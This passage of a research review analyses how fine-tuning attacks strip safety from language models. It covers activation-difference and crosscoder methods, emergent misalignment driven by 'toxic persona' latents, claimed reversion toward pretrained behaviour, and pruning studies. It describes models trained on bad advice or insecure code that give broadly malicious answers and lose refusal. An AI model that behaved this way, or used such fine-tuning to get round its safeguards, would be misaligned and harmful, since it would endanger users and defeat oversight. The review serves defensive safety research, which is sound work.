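The simplest method runs both models on the same text and subtracts their activations. With $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{ft}}(x)$ for the hidden vectors before and after fine-tuning, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{ft}}(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\right].$$

This captures a constant shift well. It misses changes that point in different directions on different prompts and cancel out, and any change that the chosen text doesn't trigger. It also combines all the effects of the training, so the effects of the training data's subject can obscure the behaviour of interest.

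A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a finer comparison. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions latents or features, and label each one by reading the texts that activate it most. Passing both models' activations through the same SAE shows which latents became more or less active after the attack. But an SAE trained on one model may have no latent for something that only the other model represents.

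A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both models. It encodes a pair of activations, one from each model, into a single sparse code $z$, and reconstructs each activation with its own decoder:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{orig}} = D_{\text{orig}}\,z, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{ft}} = D_{\text{ft}}\,z.$$

Latent $i$ therefore has one vector in each model, and the ratio of their lengths,

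$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{orig}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{orig}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert},$$

is about 0.5 if both models use the latent equally and close to 0 or 1 if only one does.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why standard crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct all activations with few latents, so common features that both models share take up the dictionary. A faint or rare change barely affects the reconstruction, even if it drives the new behaviour. Crosscoders can also show false differences, because one common way of enforcing sparsity can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

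Kassem and colleagues added a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models, and reserved 80% of the dictionary for latents that the models don't share. Their version found latents that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models they tested, while an earlier design did so in six. To check for invented features, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every unshared latent had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Comparing two models that differ only by some harmless training would be a harder test.

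The remaining approach is to make the weight change itself small enough to read. A rank-1 LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors, so its effect on an input $x$ is

$$\Delta W\,x = b\,(a^\top x).$$

The adapter responds to one direction, $a$, and writes one direction, $b$. Computing $a^\top x$ for each token shows exactly which tokens activate it. But this restriction forces training to find a solution that uses only one direction, and unrestricted fine-tuning may find a different solution.

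### Traces of the training subject

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's reveals a lot about narrow training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this method to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes. Others played a guessing game with a secret word, and six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The team averaged the activation difference at the middle layer over 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, separately for each of the first five tokens.

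When they converted these averages into tokens, 20 to 80% of the top tokens at the most informative position related to the training subject. Adding the averages to a model's activations made its answers resemble the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model trained on financial advice recommended high-growth stocks. The team also gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to identify the purpose of each model's training. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

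Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly, whatever the prompt. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. Loss rose on the training data, so the constant shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, loss fell in two of the three models, so the shift had been hurting performance there. The third model, a Gemma, did poorly under replacement along any direction, so its result is hard to interpret. Mixing one part ordinary text into ten parts training data weakened the trace considerably, although in one Llama model it also weakened the false beliefs.

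Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The trace from narrow fine-tuning was strong enough to read even when the team compared fine-tuned chat models with their pretrained versions, a comparison that also includes all the changes from chat training. The team therefore warns that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

Harmful fine-tuning is usually narrow too. Subtracting an aligned model's activations from an attacked model's might mainly show that the training data was about hacking, or that every answer began by agreeing. Such a shift could be large but unrelated to refusal. The problem may be milder for a ten-example attack, because Minder and colleagues found that fewer training examples left a weaker trace. The best protection is a control model trained on the same subject with harmless answers.

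### Personas and emergent misalignment

The most detailed comparisons concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data from a narrow domain makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They selected the 1,000 latents whose activity on 44 test prompts rose most after the training, then added each one to the original model's activations to see which caused misaligned answers. The most effective was one they named "toxic persona", which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text and to jailbreaks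 that tell a model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment, and its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of which are more likely than others to give bad advice. Strengthening one of these more likely characters lowers the loss on bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. One worry is that researchers identify the persona by studying a model that is already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting the persona directions before any misalignment training and testing them against random directions.

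*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models, using a better control. It compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, which should cancel most changes due to the subject matter. In the misaligned models, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play were more active, while latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active.

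However, most of the latents that changed most had no obvious connection to alignment. The team selected about 30 promising ones per model, and only 20% of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. How much a latent had changed didn't predict how strong its effect was. The largest differences between two models are therefore a poor guide to which differences matter, just as the largest weight changes were a poor guide to where refusal fails.

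### Does all misalignment share one direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a single direction without using a dictionary. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. Turner and colleagues had shown that a single rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix could produce emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues examined a model with several of these adapters and found that individual adapters seemed to specialise in different kinds of misalignment.

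Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which Soligo and colleagues took as evidence of a convergent representation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the similarity depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the same medical advice as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

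This fits poorly with the idea that one toxic persona is behind every case. Wang and colleagues did find the toxic persona latent active in their insecure-code models, but those models also had the most unusual mix of active latents. Different mixes that share a latent could produce quite different average directions. A cosine near zero makes a shared latent less likely, though, so GPT-4o and Olmo may differ.

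Misalignment also spreads less evenly than it would if training had changed the model's whole character. Li, Dai and colleagues measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the training prompts in the model's activations before harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts tended to receive more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Instructing a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern.

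### Does bad data erode earlier alignment?

A different account treats the misbehaviour as old rather than new. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code wears away what alignment added, so that the pretrained model's tendencies return. This is close to targeted reversal. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after training on insecure code. With $\mu_l$ for a model's average activation at layer $l$ on the insecure-code examples, it defines an alignment direction

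$$v_l = \mu_l^{\text{instruct}} - \mu_l^{\text{pretrained}}$$

and projects each model's activations onto it. In the early layers the misaligned model stays close to the instruction-tuned one. In the deeper layers its projection falls back towards the pretrained model's.

A model's projection can fall without the model moving closer to its pretrained state. Suppose the pretrained model is at $(0, 0)$, the instruction-tuned model at $(1, 0)$ and the misaligned model at $(0.4, 3)$. The projection has dropped from 1 to 0.4, but the misaligned model is about 3 units away from both other models. The measurements also use the misaligned model's own training data, so some of the drop may just reflect familiarity with that code.

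Giordani also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from identical code whose prompts gave a legitimate reason for the flaws. The two sets of gradients often pointed in opposite directions, and Giordani interprets this as a sign that training can actively reverse alignment. But Giordani subtracted the mean from the gradients before comparing them. If that mean covered both datasets, subtracting it would make the two groups' averages point in opposite directions even if the raw gradients were similar.

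The best evidence against eroded safety training as the cause of emergent misalignment comes from models without that training. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query. It already gave some misaligned answers in a few narrow areas, but training on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the safety-trained model. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require losing refusal training. It could still involve losing something else from post-training, such as the habit of answering as a helpful assistant, which would fit the weaker assistant-identity latents that Vetter and colleagues found.

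### Is this the same change as losing refusal?

Misaligned behaviour and weakened refusal often occur together. In Llama and Qwen models trained on bad advice, Kassem and colleagues found one latent that controlled misaligned behaviour and another that controlled refusal. Adding the refusal latent made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The bad advice contained no examples of complying with openly harmful requests, so the effect on refusal seems to be a side effect. Adding and subtracting the latent shows that it controls refusal, but doesn't measure how much less the models refused after training.

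Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested whether the two problems depend on the same weights. They first set to zero at most one in ten thousand of the original model's weights, choosing ones that supported bad advice but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Then they fine-tuned the pruned model on bad medical, sports or financial advice. It learned to give the bad advice as readily as an unpruned model, but the misalignment spread much less to other subjects. Weights chosen using one kind of advice usually limited the spread from another kind too, while removing random weights of similar size had no effect. Pruning had side effects, and in one case it noticeably reduced a Qwen model's coding ability.

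They then repeated the experiment after pruning the weights that help a model write harmful answers to harmful requests. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. So becoming broadly misaligned and answering harmful requests seem to depend on largely different weights.

That is still not a direct comparison with the loss of refusal. Orgad and colleagues found little overlap between the weights a model uses to refuse a request and those it uses to write a harmful answer, and their experiment on emergent misalignment concerns the second set. A closer test would be to prune the weights behind emergent misalignment, fine-tune the model on harmful requests, and check whether this still removes refusal. Results about personas are weak evidence about what a refusal-removing attack changes until someone runs that test.

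Few studies directly compare aligned models with versions attacked specifically to remove refusal, and there may be no published one that uses an SAE or crosscoder. The closest studies use simpler tools. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* applies the logit lens to coding models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Refusal tokens emerge in the later layers of the aligned model, where the attacked model has words of agreement and code instead. The code tokens could be a trace of the training subject, an effect that Minder and colleagues describe, so the missing refusal tokens are more informative.

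Lee, Lee and colleagues found that their probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts after an attack. Their baseline, a classifier that used only the words in the prompts, without either model, scored an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85. The probes did better in 67 of 72 tests, but some of the "recognition of harm" that survives an attack may reflect little more than the prompts' vocabulary.

A crosscoder trained on an aligned model and its attacked version could help distinguish reversal from override. If the latents that drive refusal stop activating on harmful prompts, that would suggest reversal, whereas if they stay active while latents that promote compliance become stronger, that would suggest override. Comparison with a second model, fine-tuned to refuse the same harmful requests, would help separate these changes from the effects of fine-tuning on harmful subject matter.

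## Does the attacked model return to its pretrained state?

Comparing an aligned model with its attacked version leaves out the pretrained model that both came from. According to one popular account, harmful fine-tuning returns the model to that pretrained state. In this account, the pretrained model could already write malware or plan a fraud, safety training only suppressed those abilities, and a few harmful examples undo that suppression. This would explain why an attacker needs so few examples.

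A model could return to its pretrained state in its weights, in its hidden vectors for the same prompts, or in the answers it gives. Identical weights would guarantee identical hidden vectors and answers, but different weights can also produce the same answers. An attacked model does not fully return to its pretrained behaviour, because it still replies to questions like an assistant, whereas a pretrained model tends to continue the text. It is still unclear whether the attack restores the pretrained model's way of handling harmful requests.

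### Skills that come back quickly

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early controlled test of the idea that fine-tuning hides abilities without removing them. (Jain and Lubana, two of the team, later led the toy-language study of safety training.) The team taught small transformers several tasks on strings from an artificial grammar, including counting how often a given letter occurs. Then they fine-tuned the models to count only the letter b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a. This created a shortcut, since a model that could already count a's could count them and add one instead of learning to count b's.

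The fine-tuned model computes $g \circ f$, where $f$ is the old skill and $g$ is a small change applied to its result. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. When pretraining had included very little counting of b's, fine-tuned models often lost the ability to count a's. At the lower of two learning rates, however, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new skill. Linear probes could usually still recover the number of a's from the residual stream.

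The team also retrained the models on the old task, counting a's. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had practised counting b's during pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had barely practised counting b's, and so had to rely on the shortcut, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and only succeeded at the higher learning rate. So the hidden skill saved only about a third of the training in the models that relied on the shortcut, where the evidence for a wrapper is best.

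A test on models that write children's stories gave a similar result. These models had learned to include plot twists, and fine-tuning then trained them to leave twists out. In four of six runs, 31 to 69% of stories still had a twist. In the other two, the share was 12%, the same as in a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists raised the share to 56% and 44% in those two runs, compared with 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

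Jain and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning could strip away a model's "safety wrapper". None of their models had safety training, so this is an analogy, though a reasonable one. It also doesn't show that the attacked model returns to its pretrained state, because deleting 15 neurons restores the ability to count a's but leaves every other change from fine-tuning in place.

Fine-tuned skills can also fade for reasons unconnected with the pretrained state. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* follows Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as it trains on pretraining data again after narrow fine-tuning. For each step $\Delta\theta$, the study splits the change in the fine-tuned task's loss into two terms:

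$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of that loss, and $H$ describes its curvature. The curvature term mattered more when narrow examples made up a larger share of the fine-tuning data. If a model is in a sharp valley of the loss, a step in any steep direction damages the skill, whether or not the step moves the model towards its pretrained weights.

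### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason why models might return to their pretrained state. It calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to stay close to its original behaviour during alignment. Rebound is the tendency of an aligned model to return quickly to that behaviour when later training opposes the alignment.

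Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A model that gives a text $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so lowering the training loss also shortens the code. An ideal compressor of several datasets would give each text its average probability across them, weighted by their sizes:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i(x)}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller fine-tuning set. Ji and colleagues derive

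$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a constant minus the code length per token for dataset $i$, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, adding fine-tuning data changes the compression of the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast. They compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a weak one under the same force.

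The theorem needs strong assumptions. It describes one model that has learned all three datasets together, with no order of training and no earlier state to return to. It also assumes that the datasets' probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, that their sizes differ enormously, and that the datasets are independent of one another. Harmful fine-tuning breaks the independence assumption because it teaches the opposite answers to the kinds of prompts in the safety data.

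The sign is also a problem. Under the definition above, $\gamma$ rises when compression improves, and in the theorem it rises for the alignment data as $D_3$ grows. Taken literally, this means the extra data makes the alignment data slightly easier to predict. This is plausible for unrelated data, which spreads probability more evenly across the possible texts. The theorem therefore compares the sizes of two effects, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning weakens alignment.

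The evidence for the claim has to come from the experiments instead. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. But the two directions use different target texts, so if earlier versions write more predictable answers, training backwards would give a lower loss even without any pull from pretraining.

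To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on a larger number of safe answers began safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained state.

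Elasticity isn't needed to explain some of this speed. If a model gives an unsafe answer probability $p$, the loss $-\log p$ pushes up that answer's log-odds with strength $1-p$. The push is 0.99 when $p = 0.01$ and 0.6 when $p = 0.4$, so a more strongly aligned model should lose safety faster at first. That can't explain why it also ends up less safe. Perhaps the longer safe training taught the model the dataset's format, which made unsafe answers in the same format easier to learn. The theorem doesn't predict the result either. If anything, its spring comparison suggests that alignment from a larger dataset should be harder to undo.

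Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data. The second result fits the theory well, though a better-trained model may simply learn faster from any new examples. The same pattern appeared when the team reversed the order and trained on negative reviews before positive ones, so the cause isn't specific to safety.

### How close do the answers come?

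A falling safety score doesn't show whether a model is returning to its pretrained state. Bach and colleagues tested this more directly by calculating the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from the pretrained model and from the aligned one. KL divergence is 0 when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The measurements come from their experiments with harmless Dolly examples, which covered Llama as well as Qwen.

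| Model | Examples chosen | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

In both models, the runs that lost more safety finished closer to the pretrained model. But Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version even in the worst run, where attack success rose from 3.2% to 15.1%. A model can evidently lose safety without most of its behaviour reverting. Answer style may also explain some of the movement toward the pretrained model. The examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, and training on them discourages the long replies that aligned models usually give.

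A model that returned to its pretrained state might still refuse some requests, because some pretrained models already do. Orgad and colleagues started pretrained models' replies with a compliant opening and counted refusals and warnings in what followed. They found them in 19% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 48% from Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included examples of refusal. After Lee, Lee and colleagues attacked the aligned version of Qwen2.5-14B, it refused almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and counted refusals differently, but it suggests that harmful fine-tuning can make a model more compliant than its pretrained version.

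There is even less evidence of a return in the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment, although their measure doesn't distinguish a change from its reverse.

### A direction back towards earlier training

The best evidence for a partial return comes from the model's representations. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, propose that a long early phase of training establishes a dominant pattern of behaviour and that alignment moves the model only a short way from it, so the model should tend to drift back during later fine-tuning. They use the model's training history to define a reversion direction, which points towards a reference point that stands in for the earlier pattern, and compare it with the drift in the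 model's representations.

When the fine-tuning data were harmless, the cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements, taken at various steps in several runs, exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This is a weak test, because activations vary far more along some directions than others.

A cosine of 0.65 still leaves most of the movement unexplained. Its square is about 0.42, so 58% of the drift's squared length lies in other directions. It also limits how close the model can get. Suppose the reversion direction points straight from the aligned model's representation to the reference point, a distance $D$ away. If the total drift has cosine $c$ with that direction, then however far the model moves, it can come no closer than

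$$D\sqrt{1-c^2} \approx 0.76\,D.$$

On this simplified picture, at least three quarters of the original distance remains.

The partial movement still matters for safety. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction, the cosine at step 100 fell from 0.65 to −0.21, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little effect on the new task. In their setup, movement along this direction probably causes some of the early damage. They don't claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety, or that they have observed the dominant pattern.

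How far this applies to harmful data is uncertain. Harmless examples don't teach the model whether to refuse, so any movement towards compliance must come from something else, such as the model's history. Harmful examples directly train the model to comply, and the smallest change that achieves this may not move it towards its pretrained state. Giordani's similar account of emergent misalignment also relies largely on a projection onto a single direction.

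### Alignment reorganises harmful generation

Orgad and colleagues found that safety training substantially changes a model's pretrained ability to write harmful answers, so fine-tuning cannot simply switch that ability back on. They disabled refusal in each aligned model, collected its harmful answers, and scored every weight by its effect on the loss for those answers, as Wei and colleagues had done for refusals. Unlike that team, they kept the sign of the effect, which separates weights that help the model write harmful answers from weights that hinder it. They then set the weights that helped most to zero, except those that ordinary tasks relied on. This removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

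Removing these weights sharply reduced harmful answers. In the hardest test, the team also disabled refusal and started each reply with a compliant opening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score still fell from 0.67 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, for requests not used to choose the weights. Removing an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most general abilities survived, but the pruned Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%.

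Pruning was much less effective on the pretrained Llama than on the aligned one. When the team allowed accuracy on a trivia test to drop by at most 0.05, they could remove 47.5% of the pretrained model's harmfulness and 92.2% of the aligned model's. These figures come from a test that left refusal in place, so some of the difference could be due to pruned models refusing more.

The team therefore disabled refusal and compared the versions of OLMo-3-7B that its developers had released after each stage of training. This time the team allowed trivia accuracy to drop by up to 0.10. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after reinforcement learning. Up to the supervised stage, pruning had worked mainly by strengthening refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, it could also disable the model's ability to write harmful answers. However, the DPO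 model had received more training of every kind, and Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled study could show whether DPO itself was responsible.

Refusal fits the wrapper idea better. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing refusal weights from only five consecutive layers disabled refusal as fully as removing them from every layer. Those five layers are roughly where Lee, Lee and colleagues located the damage in their attacked Llama. Orgad and colleagues found no similarly small group of layers for harmful generation. A model can therefore have a fairly local mechanism for refusing, while alignment has also changed the underlying way it writes harmful answers.

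The pruning results are evidence against a simple return to the pretrained state. In the pretrained Llama, writing harmful answers seems to depend heavily on weights that ordinary tasks also use, whereas in the aligned version it depends on a small set of weights that researchers can remove separately. To restore the pretrained arrangement, an attack would have to make harmful answers depend on the shared weights again, which isn't necessary to disable refusal. Pruning an attacked model in the same way would test whether this had happened. If harmful answers and general ability then declined together, as in the pretrained Llama, the attack would have reversed the separation as well as disabling refusal.

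Orgad and colleagues also ran the steps in the opposite order, pruning models first and then fine-tuning them on 30 harmful examples. This largely restored harmful generation as measured by the automatic harmfulness score, so the underlying knowledge had survived. Another model then rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user when each reply also began with a compliant opening. The median rating was 9 out of 10 for models fine-tuned without pruning, but lower for the pruned models, many of whose answers looked like harmful responses but contained little usable content. Harmless fine-tuning restored much less in some models. After training on Dolly, the pruned Llama scored 0.036, compared with 0.300 for the unpruned one, although the gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.153 with pruning and 0.224 without. Harmful fine-tuning can evidently rebuild a missing part of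 the mechanism that turns knowledge into harmful answers, either by relearning the deleted weights or by using others.

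## Is safety forgotten by accident or undone specifically?

Even if an attacked model doesn't fully return to its pretrained state, it could have lost its safety because it forgot things generally or because the harmful data specifically cancelled its safety training. Researchers have tested these explanations by comparing the loss of safety with the loss of other abilities, and the effects of harmful data with those of harmless data. They have also measured how quickly safety returns after an attack.

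### Is safety lost before other abilities?

Models can lose nearly all their refusals with little other damage. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports a refusal rate below 1% after harmful fine-tuning, with no apparent loss on two general benchmarks. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety while leaving general knowledge nearly unchanged. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries. Attack success rose from 0 to 15.4%, while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 45.81 to 45.78.

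However, MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, which involved far more data than safety training. A fairer comparison would use an ability that the model learned as recently as refusal. Guo and colleagues came close to this by training models on science questions or news articles, then on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Llama's science result is uninformative because the science training didn't raise its accuracy, which was 92.6% before and 90.9% after. The news training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the Alpaca examples then lowered it to 37.9, erasing about a fifth of the gain. In two safety-trained versions of the same model, the Alpaca examples raised attack success from 0% to 72.4% in one and 67.5% in the other.

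This supports the view that safety is unusually fragile, but general forgetting had also begun. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after the 100 examples. Random guessing scores 25, so the model lost nearly a third of its score above chance. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0, and Guo and colleagues attribute part of the damage at that scale to catastrophic forgetting.

Fine-tuning doesn't always erode safety first. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that training on code could cause large losses in mathematics and reasoning without affecting safety. After harmless fine-tuning, one model in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) refused 100% of harmful prompts, while its refusal of safe prompts rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. These cases don't fit well with the idea that models lose refusal first because they learn it most shallowly.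 What a model forgets also seems to depend on the new data.

### Does harmless data do the same damage?

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2 7B on either harmful examples or, as a control, SST2, a sentiment task. They tracked the loss on harmful answers, which falls as those answers become more probable. Training on the harmful examples lowered this loss sharply, on unseen examples as well as on the training set, and made the model's replies much more harmful. Training on SST2 raised the loss slightly and hardly changed how harmful the replies were. If fine-tuning on any data made the model drift back towards compliance, the loss should have fallen in both cases.

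The loss alone would be a poor measure of refusal because it is averaged over every token in the answer. Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens and fine-tuning raises the probability of the first from 0.01 to 0.5. That change could be enough to end refusal, but it lowers the average loss by only about 0.02 per token. The judged replies are better evidence. The control matched the number of training steps but not the distance the weights moved, and learning to output a sentiment label may require little movement.

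*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a different result for the same task. Attack success rose after training Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on SST2, and after training on school mathematics or code. Differences in the initial safety training or the fine-tuning could explain the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues provide a more informative comparison. The table shows attack success for three aligned models after training on different data.

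| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| School mathematics | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Mathematics and 100 harmful examples | 93.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

Adding 100 harmful examples to the mathematics data raised the success rate of attacks on Llama from 7.6% to 93.6% but barely changed the model's mathematics accuracy (84.9% without them and 84.7% with them). Most of the damage therefore came from what the harmful examples taught. Harmless data also did real damage. Asif and Amiri likewise found that training on school mathematics weakened refusal substantially, though less than harmful training did.

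Harmless examples evidently damage safety more when they push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones, but much of the damage occurs without that similarity. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data. Training Llama on the 100 least similar examples still brought attack success to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With another ranking method, the least similar examples brought it to 66.7%. In one safety-trained version, the least similar examples did more damage than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

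The training method also affects how much safety is lost. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 100 Alpaca examples, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues found that limiting the size of the gradients was not enough to protect safety, so how far the weights move is probably not the whole explanation.

### Accidental forgetting can hide an ability

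A model that performs worse after new training may still have the underlying ability. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) showed that a different prompt can restore abilities a model seems to have lost, as cited in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the weights must still have supported those abilities. This kind of forgetting is therefore hard to distinguish from new training overriding an ability that is still there.

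Palit and colleagues studied how this happens. They taught a small transformer two sets of facts about fictional people, A and B, and then new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw A again, and later declined slowly. To explain this, they built a simpler model in which each fact has a key,

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

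where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. While the model learns new facts, the hidden vector of every old fact moves at a rate of approximately

$$-\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient over the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, these errors agree and push every old fact in the same direction. The shift makes the new kind of answer win, but it largely preserves the positions of the old facts relative to one another. Removing it restored recall of A almost completely during the collapse. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the errors mostly cancelled out, leaving only slow forgetting.

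Harmless fine-tuning might hide refusals in a similar way. The data contain no refusals, so their errors could all favour other ways of starting a reply. This is speculation, since Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than safety. Their account also allows for some recovery as training continues. In five of the six Llama and Qwen models that Guo and colleagues trained on Alpaca, attack success was lower after 5,000 examples than after 100. This is weak evidence of recovery, because the models' general knowledge had deteriorated so much by then.

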